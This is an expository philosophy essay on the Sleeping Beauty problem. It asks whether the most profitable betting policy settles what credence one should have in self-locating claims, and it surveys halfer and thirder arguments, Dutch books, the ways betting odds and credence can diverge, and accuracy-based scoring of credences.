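# Does the Best Betting Policy Settle What You Should Believe About Your Own Situation?

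## The question and the experiment behind it

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he came to believe that he himself was making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) presents his earlier ignorance as a kind that no further description of the world would remove. Perry could have believed that the bearded man in the blue shirt was making a mess, or even that John Perry was, and still have kept searching.

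Such beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), so that someone who has no idea how a fair coin landed has credence 1/2 in Heads. When people are unsure of their own position in the world, it can be hard to say what their credences ought to be, even if everybody agrees on all the facts of the case. It is often much easier to say how they ought to bet. That has made it tempting to work backwards from the betting to the belief, in four steps:

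1. Describe a game in which the agent bets on the claim in question, and imagine her playing it many times.
2. Find the policy that would earn her the most.
3. Work out the credence with which that policy would be the best one to follow.
4. Conclude that she ought to have that credence.

The best policy can usually be found by arithmetic. Inferring a credence from it requires a theory of how beliefs lead to actions, and the inference moves from what would pay to what one should believe. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes the same project in the opposite direction, where one starts with the candidate credences, works out what each would have the agent do in some game, and asks whether that looks sensible from the outside. ("De se" means self-locating.) Nearly all of this work starts from one thought experiment.

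### The Sleeping Beauty experiment

On Sunday, experimenters explain the procedure to a volunteer, Beauty, and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until Wednesday. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday awakening. She cannot tell from the room which day it is. On Wednesday she wakes somewhere noticeably different, so she knows the experiment is over. The question is what credence she should have in Heads when she wakes during the experiment.

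A run is one whole performance of the experiment, from Sunday to Wednesday, and an awakening is one occasion during it when Beauty is awake and the experimenters ask her the question. A Heads run contains one awakening and a Tails run contains two, so there are three situations she might be in: Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails, and Tuesday after Tails. The two Tails situations belong to the same possible world and differ only in Beauty's location within it, which is why her uncertainty is partly self-locating. The drug is dispensable because, as Elga (2000) remarks in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, it is enough that Beauty believes the set-up to be as described.

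The problem has more than one origin. Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher in London, devised similar cases in unpublished work in the 1980s. In his versions, the sleep lasted many days and the sleeper woke either every day or on one day picked at random. He later published the work in *One Self* (Zuboff 1990), an essay on personal identity. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein came to the problem from game theory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) studies agents who forget what they once knew, and its fifth example is a version of the experiment. According to Elga, they gave reasons for two different answers and declined to choose between them. Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from Zuboff's work, named the problem. Elga's short article brought it to the attention of philosophers generally, and David Lewis replied in 2001, defending the answer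 Elga had rejected.

### The case for 1/2 and the case for 1/3

Halfers hold that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2. On Sunday it was 1/2, because she knew the coin was fair. She also knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however it landed, so waking up rules nothing out. She has forgotten nothing relevant and learned nothing new, so she has no reason to change her credence.

This rests on two general principles. The Principal Principle requires credences to match known objective chances, so Beauty's credence in Heads on Sunday should be 1/2. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires that someone who is certain what credence she will have tomorrow, without new information or any mental mishap in the meantime, should have that credence today. If Beauty is sure on Sunday that she will wake on Monday with credence 1/3 in Heads, she should apparently have credence 1/3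 already, which would be absurd for a fair coin.

Thirders answer 1/3. The argument most people remember is that over many runs of the experiment, about a third of the awakenings follow Heads. Elga relied on a different argument, which compares the three situations two at a time. Suppose first that Beauty wakes and is told that the coin landed Tails. The two Tails situations feel exactly alike, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should give them equal credence. Now suppose instead that she is told it is Monday. The experimenters have to wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait to toss it until Monday night, and her credence should not depend on when they toss it. If they do wait, she is thinking about a fair coin that has not been tossed yet, so her credence in Heads should be 1/2. Monday with Heads and Monday with Tails therefore deserve equal credence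 too. All three situations then have the same credence, and since their credences must add up to 1, each gets 1/3.

Elga accepts that this breaks the Reflection Principle and takes the case as a counterexample to it. He explains that the date has no bearing on the coin on Sunday, but does when Beauty wakes. If today is Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, and if today is Tuesday, it should be 0. Her overall credence must be a weighted average of those two figures. Since her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, her credence in Heads is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

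Other thirders dispute the claim that she learns nothing. Peterson, in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, asks the reader to imagine a hundred awakenings after Tails instead of two. "I am awake now" then looks like information Beauty is far more likely to get if the coin landed Tails. Halfers reply that she was bound to get it either way, and knew this on Sunday. Peterson reports that most philosophers side with the thirders but disagree about the best argument for that view. According to Schwarz, who gave a talk on the problem at the Australian National University in 2009, the answer depends on whether rationality places genuine constraints on how a person's beliefs at different times relate to each other. If it does, halfing is the most plausible answer, and if it does not, thirding follows.

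None of these considerations involves a bet, and Elga says so about his own argument. A thirder can therefore reject the inference from best policy to correct belief without giving up 1/3.

### What halfers say about Monday

Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in Heads should be when she learns that it is Monday. Lewis started with credence 1/2 in Monday after Heads and 1/2 in Tails, which gives each of the two Tails days 1/4 if divided evenly. Learning that it is Monday rules out Tuesday after Tails. This leaves 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, so her credence in Heads rises to 2/3.

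This result is odd if the toss is still to come, since Beauty is then more confident of Heads than of Tails on a coin she knows is fair. Lewis defended it by arguing that the Principal Principle applies only to people without "inadmissible" evidence, the kind one might get from an oracle or a time traveller, and that Beauty gets such evidence when she learns that it is Monday, because she learns that she is not yet in the future. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, objects that Beauty also learns about her place in time when she wakes inside the experiment, with Sunday over, and that Lewis gave no reason why this should be irrelevant to the coin if learning that it is Monday is relevant. The objection is good because it challenges the premise that Beauty learns nothing on waking, on which his 1/2 depended.

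Double halfers keep the credence in Heads at 1/2 before and after Beauty learns it is Monday. They avoid Lewis's 2/3 but give up conditionalisation, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence, under which one eliminates the possibilities the evidence excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. That rule requires anyone who starts with 1/2 in Heads and gives Tuesday any credence to end above 1/2 after learning it is Monday.

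| Position | Credence in Heads on waking | Credence in Heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer, following Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Giving up conditionalisation here is less drastic than it sounds, because the rule already fails for ordinary beliefs about the time. At half past eleven, a professor may be certain that it is not yet noon. Conditionalisation never lowers a certainty, so under that rule he could never come to believe that noon had arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that the rule needs amending or supplementing for self-locating beliefs, but not on how to do it.

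### The thirder rule in general

"Halfer" and "thirder" are names for methods, and in other experiments the same methods give other fractions. The thirder's method is easy to state in full. Let r be an outcome of the toss, P(r) its chance, and n(r) the number of awakenings in a run with outcome r at which Beauty would have exactly the information she has now. Her credence in r should be proportional to P(r) × n(r). Conitzer writes it as a fraction, where the sum runs over every possible outcome s:

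credence in r = P(r) × n(r) / sum of P(s) × n(s)

In the basic case, Heads gives 1/2 × 1 and Tails gives 1/2 × 2. The sum is 3/2, so the credence in Heads is 1/2 divided by 3/2, which is 1/3. If Beauty knows it is Monday, each outcome has only one matching awakening, and the rule gives 1/2, as in the table.

The thirder's rule seems less plausible when the numbers are large. Bostrom imagines that the experimenters wake Beauty on a million further days if the coin lands Tails. Under the rule, her credence in Heads on waking should then be 1 in 1,000,002, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Bostrom thinks this is too much confidence that a fair coin will land Tails. He then extends the reasoning from awakenings to people. Suppose physicists find two cosmological theories equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who reasoned like the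 thirder could declare the theory with more observers about a trillion times likelier without waiting for an experiment to test them. A thirder can resist this extension by treating extra people differently from extra awakenings of the same person, but must still accept the 1 in 1,000,002 figure for Beauty.

Double halfers have had trouble finding a general rule. A natural candidate, the Halfer Rule, eliminates the possible worlds that the evidence excludes, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, and ignores how many awakenings each contains. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, tests it with two fair coins. Beauty wakes on both days however the coins land. She sees how the first coin landed on Monday and how the second landed on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart, so she does not know which day it is.

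Suppose she sees Heads. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should surely be 1/2, since the result of one fair coin gives her no information about whether the other matches it. But the Halfer Rule eliminates only the world with two Tails, leaving three worlds with credence 1/3 each, and the coins match in just one of them. Her credence in a match would also be 1/3 if she saw Tails, so she can be certain on Sunday that it will drop from 1/2 to 1/3. This violates the Reflection Principle, which was one of the main reasons for being a halfer. The thirder rule gives 1/2, because she might see Heads at four equally weighted awakenings, and two of them are in the world where both coins landed Heads.

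A halfer can get the right figure by treating the present awakening as a random draw from the awakenings that actually occur. But in a case devised by John Pittard, this approach leads two people with the same information to different credences.

### Policies, payouts and two kinds of reasoner

The inference from best policy to correct belief does not rely on these arguments, and the basic experiment is enough to explain it. A policy is a rule for what to do on every occasion that looks the same to the agent. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this restriction with an absentminded driver who has to take the second motorway exit, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. He can adopt the policy "always turn off" or "never turn off", but not "turn off at the second exit". Beauty is in the same position, and cannot plan to do one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday.

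Suppose that at every awakening the experimenters offer Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed Heads. A policy's ex ante expected payout is the average total it would bring in, computed before the run begins. If the ticket costs 40 cents, always buying gains 60 cents in a Heads run and loses 80 cents, on two tickets, in a Tails run, for an average loss of 10 cents. At 30 cents, it gains 70 cents or loses 60, for an average gain of 5 cents. The break-even price is a third of a dollar, so the best policy is to buy below that price and refuse above it. Someone considering a single ticket would buy it whenever the price in dollars was lower than her credence in Heads. The best policy therefore matches a credence of 1/3, and by the last step of the inference, that is the credence Beauty should have. A halfer can accept the whole calculation and still reject that last step.

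The step before it is also open to question, because it assumed that Beauty weighs only the ticket in front of her. She would do so under causal decision theory, where she judges an act by what it causes. Buying this ticket does not cause her to buy another, so she counts one loss in the Tails case. Under evidential decision theory, she judges an act by what she would expect on learning that she had done it. The two Tails awakenings are exactly alike, so if she buys now, she can expect to buy on the other day too, and she counts two losses in the Tails case. The same purchases can therefore point to different credences, depending on which decision theory Beauty follows.

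## Why betting odds are taken to reveal belief

The last two steps of the inference treat a person's bets as a guide to what she believes, or ought to believe. Philosophers did this long before the Sleeping Beauty problem was posed. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, used the idea in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently a few years later. Both wanted to give degrees of belief a definite numerical meaning, and they based it on the bets people are willing to make.

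### Measuring belief by bets

If Ann's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to her on average, so at that price she is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. Her fair betting odds are the odds at which she is indifferent, which here means risking 60 cents to gain 40. An observer who knows that price can divide it by the prize to find her credence.

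De Finetti had a way of discouraging people from naming a false price. Ann names a price for a ticket, and an opponent then decides whether she has to buy or sell it at that price. Suppose she thinks the ticket is worth 60 cents. If she says 70 cents, the opponent can make her buy it for 10 cents more than she thinks it is worth. If she says 50 cents, the opponent can make her sell it for 10 cents less. Her safest course is to name the price that matches her credence.

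According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, de Finetti wavered between two views of how betting rates relate to degrees of belief. On the first, a degree of belief is a betting rate, meaning the price of a fair ticket divided by its prize. A Beauty who is indifferent to paying a third of a dollar for a ticket with a $1 prize then has credence 1/3 by definition. On the second, the betting rate only measures her degree of belief, and the measurement can be wrong, as when a thermometer left in the sun gives the wrong air temperature.

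### What a sure loss proves

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 in any weather, so she loses 20 cents. If both credences were 0.4, she would sell the same two tickets for 80 cents in total and have to pay out $1, again losing 20 cents. She avoids a sure loss only if her two credences add up to 1.

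The Dutch book theorem generalises this. The axioms of probability require that no credence is below 0, that logical truths get credence 1, and that for two claims which cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the separate credences. Credences that obey these axioms are called coherent. If someone's betting rates break any of the axioms, some set of bets at those rates guarantees her a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if her betting rates obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. By her own credences, each bet at a fair price has an average value of zero, so any finite set of them also averages zero, which would be impossible if the set lost money in every case.

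The two theorems together show that credences must fit with each other, but not which coherent credences are correct. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain are coherent, but so are 0.99 and 0.01, even for someone in the middle of a drought. Similarly, Beauty would be coherent with credences of 1/2 in Heads and 1/2 in Tails, or with 1/3 in Heads and 2/3 in Tails.

Richard Pettigrew has tried to extend the Dutch book method to people who violate the Principal Principle, for instance by having credence 0.9 in Heads for a coin they know to be fair. But his bets guarantee only an expected loss, calculated from the chances, and the person might well make money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that an expected loss is less clearly a sign of irrationality than a sure loss.

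Even the basic argument needs more than mathematics. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides arguments of this type into three premises. The second is always a theorem, but the first has to connect credences to bets, and the third has to connect exposure to a loss with a fault in the credences. Ann can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. She might even profit from her incoherence, because she is also willing to sell both tickets at 60 cents each, which would bring in $1.20 against a payout of $1. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He answers that people should accept bets that are better than fair as well as those that are exactly fair. A coherent person with credence 0.5 in rain would then also sell both tickets at 60 cents each. Incoherence therefore gives Ann no sure gains that she could not have had anyway, and it still exposes her to sure losses.

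Ramsey thought the real problem was inconsistency. Ann would pay $1.20 for a package that is certain to be worth $1, just because it comes as two tickets. That is a fault in how she values things, whether or not a bookmaker ever exploits it. This diagnosis assumes that she should value two bets together at the sum of what she would pay for each, which is not always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might be willing to risk $2 on either of two bets, but not on both, because he could end up walking home.

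The same article describes a case in which the safest betting rate is a bad guide to belief. Ann must post odds on a mathematical claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. Any rate between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, because the answer is logically fixed, while a rate of 0 or 1 at least gives her a chance of being right. Yet a credence of 1/2 seems to reflect her evidence much better than either extreme. Even if an ideal reasoner would know all the logical truths, Ann does not, and she has to believe something in the meantime. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, raises the more general worry that these arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, when it is not clear that preferences have anything to do with whether a belief is reasonable as a belief.

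### Bets spread over time

A diachronic Dutch book uses bets made at different times, and philosophers have used it to argue about how beliefs should change. Suppose Ann has credence 1/2 that the barometer will fall tonight, and credence 0.8 in rain on the assumption that it does. Conditionalisation requires her to move to 0.8 if she learns that it has fallen. She plans to move to 0.6 instead. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three tickets in advance, all at prices she considers fair:

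| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| $1 if the barometer falls and it rains | 40 cents |
| 80 cents if the barometer does not fall | 40 cents |
| 20 cents if the barometer falls | 10 cents |

She has spent 90 cents. If the barometer does not fall, she collects 80 cents and loses 10. If it falls, she collects 20 cents from the third ticket, and the first ticket becomes an ordinary ticket on rain. The bookmaker buys it back for 60 cents, which she now considers fair. She has then received 80 cents in total, so she again loses 10, whether or not it rains.

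David Lewis devised this argument, and Paul Teller first reported it in print in 1973. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker needs to know in advance how Ann will depart from conditionalisation, so the argument counts only against planning to depart from it, not against ending up with a different credence without a plan. Dmitri Gallow has since shown that people who do conditionalise can also fall victim to such a book if the pieces of evidence they might receive overlap.

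Van Fraassen constructed a similar book against anyone who violates the Reflection Principle, as Elga's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem does. But some violations look sensible. In William Talbott's example, a woman remembers having spaghetti last night and is nearly certain of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and have credence 0.1 that she had spaghetti on that date. She should not lower her credence today because of that. Similarly, in David Christensen's example, someone who has taken a drug that will soon make him believe he can fly should not start believing it now.

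If every sure loss over time shows irrationality, both of these people are irrational. Christensen responds that bets made at different times do not reveal the kind of inconsistency that bets made at one time do. This response also undermines the argument for conditionalisation, which many people want to keep. Rachael Briggs tries to separate the two arguments. Someone who plans not to conditionalise loses money on the bets in every possible world, while someone who violates Reflection loses only in worlds where she has the beliefs she actually has. Briggs therefore thinks the second person merely doubts herself. Anna Mahtani objects that Briggs's test wrongly classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence.

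Simon Huttegger thinks all such losses reveal a departure from an ideal of consistency, but he allows that the departure may be the best option in bad circumstances. This seems right about the spaghetti. A clever bookmaker could take money from the woman because she forgets, but distrusting a clear memory would be a worse mistake. Beauty is also in unusually bad circumstances, so Hitchcock's bets against halfers, which run from Sunday into the experiment, should be judged with caution.

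### Acting as if one had a credence

Ramsey also had a more general method that starts from preferences between options of any kind, not just bets for money. It belongs to a family of results called representation theorems. Suppose an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, for example that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. By these theorems, there is then a set of credences and a set of utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome) such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the credences. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley argues that Ramsey's version should be understood as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief.

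Such a theorem establishes that a model of a certain kind fits her choices, but it does not follow that the credences in the model are hers. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that nothing in the theorems indicates that a probability function built from preferences must match the agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that the theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief are nor justify requiring them to obey the axioms.

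Ann's betting odds can differ from her credence. She is indifferent to buying her ticket at 60 cents, so the obvious model gives her credence 0.6 in rain. But her credence might instead be 0.5, with money worth one and a half times as much to her on wet days, when she needs a taxi. At 60 cents, she stands to gain 40 cents if it rains, which she values like 60 cents on a dry day, and to lose 60 cents if it stays dry, so with credence 0.5 in each she is indifferent. Both models predict the same choices for this ticket and every other bet she might make on the weather. To choose between them, an observer has to know something about what she values, which these bets cannot reveal. Ann may also have no opinion about the weather and be buying tickets for an employer who gave her a price list.

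Whether she *should* have the credence in the model is a further question. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, sets out an argument from repeated bets, in which a bettor wants to win as much as possible over many trials. The bettor finds out, by experiment or calculation, which strategy would win the most in total, and then which probabilities would give that strategy the highest expected winnings. She ought to act as if those were her credences. Adlam notes that this does not necessarily mean the bettor ought to have those credences. She grants the inference for the sake of argument, because rejecting it would only make it harder for her opponents to defend their view that certain self-locating credences are rationally compelling.

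Inferring belief from the best betting strategy looks harmless in everyday repeated bets, because the same facts support both. If a bent coin has landed Heads in 70% of a large number of tosses, acting on a probability of 0.7 is likely to earn the most, and 0.7 is also a sensible credence. But the tosses justify that credence, so someone who had watched them and never placed a bet would have just as good a reason to hold it.

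Ramsey seems to have become more cautious about the psychology after "Truth and Probability". In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he dropped the earlier paper's psychological reading of subjective probability and instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### Ordinary cases where odds and credence differ

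The odds a person accepts can differ from her credence even without a memory-erasing drug. Ramsey had already noticed that offering someone a bet may change her opinion, and compared this to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs it.

Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, gives an example in which you think each of two candidates has a 50% chance of winning tomorrow's election. A stranger offers to pay you $20 if the first candidate wins, and you would pay him $10 if the second wins. At your credence of 50%, the bet is worth $5 to you on average. If he offers the same odds with $10,000 of your money at stake, the bet is worth $5,000 at that credence, but you should probably wonder what he knows. The bet breaks even at a credence of 1/3 in the first candidate, so if his offer would lower your credence below that, you should refuse. An observer could then learn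 little from your refusal about the 50% you started with.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, who use other cases to attack betting arguments about Beauty, reply that the odds still match the credence you have after hearing the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson respond that the bet was supposed to measure your earlier credence. They also describe a case in which the reply fails, where a bookmaker asks you to commit to a price and only then tells you which side of the bet you must take. This is de Finetti's own procedure, except that the bookmaker may know more than you do. Suppose the bet is on a fair coin that he may already have seen. He would make the same offer however it landed, so your credence stays at 1/2. If you name 50 cents for a $1 ticket on Heads and he has seen the coin, he will sell you the ticket after Tails and buy it from you after Heads. You lose 50 cents either way, even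 though nothing is wrong with your credence.

Betting on an outcome can also affect it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson mention a person who is confident of falling asleep tonight but would lie awake trying if there were money on it. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, imagines a snooker player with credence 0.2 in potting a ball who would not stake £1,000 on it at 4 to 1, because the pressure might spoil the shot.

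A person may have no fixed betting rate for their own actions, a point Rabinowicz and Eriksson take from Wolfgang Spohn. Suppose I doubt that I will wash the dishes tonight. I would pay $900 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if I wash them, and then I would wash them. I would not pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 for doing so, although the ratio of price to prize is the same.

Winning a bet may be of no use to the bettor. Rees reports that the bookmaker William Hill took £119 in bets that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would end the world. Nobody would be alive to collect the winnings, so the odds a person would accept on that bet have little to do with how likely they think the outcome is.

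Accepting a bet can also be evidence about the claim being bet on. If I am fairly sure that I am not a gambler and someone offers me a bet on it, taking the bet is a reason to think I was wrong. An evidential decision theorist will allow for this when she sets her price, but a causal decision theorist will not, because taking one bet does not cause anyone to become a gambler.

Assuming causal decision theory, Rabinowicz and Eriksson say roughly that the most you should pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true is your credence, given that you are offered the bet, that the claim would be true if you took it. This equals your plain credence in the claim if being offered the bet gives you no information about the claim and taking the bet has no effect on whether it is true.

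People who bet on their beliefs as a matter of principle have run into the same difficulty. *Betting*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum with a culture of betting, recommends generally accepting a proposed bet or else changing one's beliefs until the bet is no longer profitable. It also lists exceptions, including a case of Rischel's with two superhuman predictors. Omega mainly wants your money, and offers only bets that it expects you to take and lose. Omicron mainly wants to mislead you, and offers only bets that it expects you to refuse while changing your mind in the wrong direction. If you don't know which of them has approached you, it seems best neither to accept the bet nor to change your belief, so you turn down a bet that looks excellent by your own credence. The case is a little unstable because, as a commenter on Rischel's post points out, sufficiently good predictors would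 foresee this and never approach you. Even so, the best policy for responding to bets in this case differs from betting on one's beliefs.

Odds are a safe guide to credence when all of these conditions hold:

- The agent values money in proportion to the amount, has no liking or distaste for gambling, and values a dollar equally whether the claim is true or false.
- She will collect if she wins and pay if she loses.
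- Neither the offer nor the side she has to take gives her any information about the claim.
- Making the bet does not affect whether the claim is true and, if she follows evidential decision theory, is not evidence about it either.
- The number of bets she makes, and the amount she stakes in total, do not depend on whether the claim is true.

Beauty's tickets don't meet the last condition, because she buys more of them after Tails. Her odds may still match her credence, but showing that they do requires a separate argument.

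## What the long run counts

One such argument counts awakenings. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin lands Heads about 500 times, giving about 500 awakenings, and Tails about 500 times, giving about 1,000. About a third of the awakenings therefore follow Heads. When Beauty wakes, she knows she is in an awakening of this kind but cannot tell which, so it seems her credence in Heads should be 1/3. Elga used this reasoning to introduce the answer 1/3, and Downey (2015) considers it the most persuasive argument for that answer.

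Halfers accept all of these figures. But 500 of the 1,000 runs are Heads runs, so the same tosses also give a ratio of 1/2. The two sides disagree about which ratio should guide Beauty's belief on a single occasion.

### Awakenings or runs

Ratios often depend on what you count. If half of a town's buses carry 10 people and half carry 20, two thirds of the passengers are on the fuller buses. A passenger who wakes from a nap with no idea which bus he is on should think he is probably on a fuller one. Thirders think Beauty is in much the same position. Halfers can reply that all the buses are on the road at the same time, whereas Beauty's experiment takes place only once, so either all of her awakenings follow Heads or none do.

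Groisman (2008) tries to keep both ratios in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*. He imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin many times, adding one green ball to a box after each Heads and two red balls after each Tails. The chance that a given toss adds a green ball is 1/2. If the machine later picks a ball at random from the full box, the chance that it is green is 1/3. The two figures do not conflict because they are the chances of different events. Groisman thinks the halfer and the thirder are likewise answering different questions, one about tossing the coin and the other about waking up.

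This explains why both answers are tempting, but Beauty still has to choose between them. She knows that her present awakening is a Heads-awakening if and only if the coin landed Heads, so she cannot coherently have credence 1/3 in one of these claims and 1/2 in the other. Groisman says that she should answer 1/3 on waking, and that her belief that the coin is fair does not change. Thirders accept both points, but most halfers would reject the first.

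The box also illustrates an assumption behind the count. Picking a ball at random from the full box gives green with probability 1/3, but picking a toss at random and then one of the balls it added gives green with probability 1/2. Nobody picks Beauty's awakening by either method. If she treats it as a random draw from the awakenings of all 1,000 runs, she already assumes that each awakening should get the same weight, and the halfer disputes that assumption.

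Adding more awakenings does little to settle the dispute. Groisman imagines Beauty waking on 365 days after Tails and on one day after Heads, and finds it much harder to defend 1/2 against 1/366 as the probability of Heads. Bostrom, however, thought that a similar case with a million extra awakenings made the thirder look overconfident.

### A ticket on Heads

Betting might seem to decide between the ratios, since using the wrong one will lose money. The earlier ticket paid $1 on Heads, and Beauty could buy one at every awakening. Over 1,000 runs she buys 1,500 tickets and 500 of them win, so the break-even price is a third of a dollar.

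Now suppose that only Monday's ticket counts. The experimenters still offer her a ticket at every awakening, so that she can't infer the day from the offer, but they cancel any Tuesday ticket and refund her. Over 1,000 runs, 1,000 of her tickets count, and 500 of those win. If each ticket costs q dollars, she breaks even when q is 1/2.

It would be a mistake to credit thirders with the price of 1/3 and halfers with the price of 1/2. A thirder on waking has credence 1/3 in each of Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails, and Tuesday after Tails. To her, a Monday-only ticket has an expected value of

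1/3 × (1 − q) + 1/3 × (−q) + 1/3 × 0 = (1 − 2q)/3

which is zero when q is 1/2. A third of her credence falls on a day when the ticket has no effect, and she divides the rest evenly between Heads and Tails. She therefore pays 50 cents for a ticket on Heads while believing that the coin probably landed Tails.

A halfer can also arrive at 1/3 when every ticket counts, provided that she prices the whole policy of buying at each awakening instead of a single purchase. She has credence 1/2 that the policy wins once and credence 1/2 that it loses twice, so its expected value is

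1/2 × (1 − q) + 1/2 × (−2q) = (1 − 3q)/2

which is zero when q is 1/3. The best price depends on which tickets count, and people with either credence can find it.

There is an exception. A halfer who follows Lewis has credence 1/2 in Monday after Heads and 1/4 in each of the two Tails days. If she prices one Monday-only ticket by itself, its expected value is

1/2 × (1 − q) + 1/4 × (−q) + 1/4 × 0 = (2 − 3q)/4

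which is zero when q is 2/3. She would be glad to pay 60 cents. Over 1,000 runs, her tickets would cost her $600 and pay $500, for a loss of $100.

Her price of 2/3 equals her credence in Heads after learning that it is Monday, because a ticket that counts only on Monday is in effect a bet on Heads on the condition that it is Monday. A double halfer who has the same three credences on waking would get the same price from this calculation, although she would pay only 50 cents if someone told her it was Monday. Either halfer could avoid the loss by pricing the whole policy, which breaks even at 50 cents because exactly one ticket counts however the coin lands. The loss is therefore a problem for the combination of these credences with pricing each ticket separately, and it does not show which of the two to give up.

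### Counting errors instead of dollars

Since beliefs are supposed to be true and not just profitable, some philosophers score credences by their accuracy. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, define the inaccuracy of a credence as the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If Beauty's credence in Heads is p, her inaccuracy at an awakening is (1 − p)² if the coin landed Heads and p² if it landed Tails.

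Squaring the difference ensures that someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely minimises her expected error by having credence 0.7. With the plain difference, she would do best by moving all the way to 1. A score is called strictly proper if a person always expects to do best with the credence she actually thinks right.

Beauty should then aim for the lowest expected error. But she makes two errors in a Tails run, and she can either add them together or average them. If she adds them, her expected error per run is

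1/2 × (1 − p)² + 1/2 × 2p²

The slope of this expression is 3p − 1, so it is lowest when p is 1/3. If she averages the two errors, they count as one, and her expected error is

1/2 × (1 − p)² + 1/2 × p²

The slope is now 2p − 1, so the best credence is 1/2.

| Credence in Heads | Expected total error per run | Expected average error per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

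Kierland and Monton consider both methods defensible, so they allow Beauty either credence. But if Tails leads to a duplicate of Beauty instead of a second awakening, they think her credence should be 1/2. Only one of the two people is Beauty, so she has only one error to minimise however the coin lands.

*Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, extends this result from the squared-error score to every strictly proper score. Adding errors and averaging them give different weights to the three possible awakenings, whichever score is used. Adding gives each awakening a weight of 1/2, or 1/3 once the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Averaging gives 1/2 to the Heads awakening and 1/4 to each Tails awakening. Under any strictly proper score, the credences that match these weights do best in expectation. Accuracy therefore gives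 no independent support to either answer, since someone unsure whether to count awakenings or runs will be equally unsure whether to add errors or average them.

The same post considers averaging over all the awakenings in several runs. The best credence is then the expected proportion of Heads-awakenings among them. With one run, the best credence is 1/2. With two runs, the proportion is 1 if both coins land Heads, 0 if both land Tails, and 1/3 if they differ, because one of the three awakenings follows Heads. The best credence for two runs is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12. It approaches 1/3 as the number of runs increases.

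This is awkward for both thirders and halfers. If Beauty went through 1,000 runs and could not tell them apart, even someone who averaged in this way would tell her to have a credence close to 1/3. So the thirder's count may be correct for the long series but not for the single run that Beauty faces. But a halfer who accepts this method must say that Beauty's credence about today's coin depends on how many other runs she is booked for, even though they use separate tosses, which seems hard to believe. A halfer who averages within each run avoids this dependence, but has to explain why Beauty should treat the runs separately if she cannot tell which one she is in.

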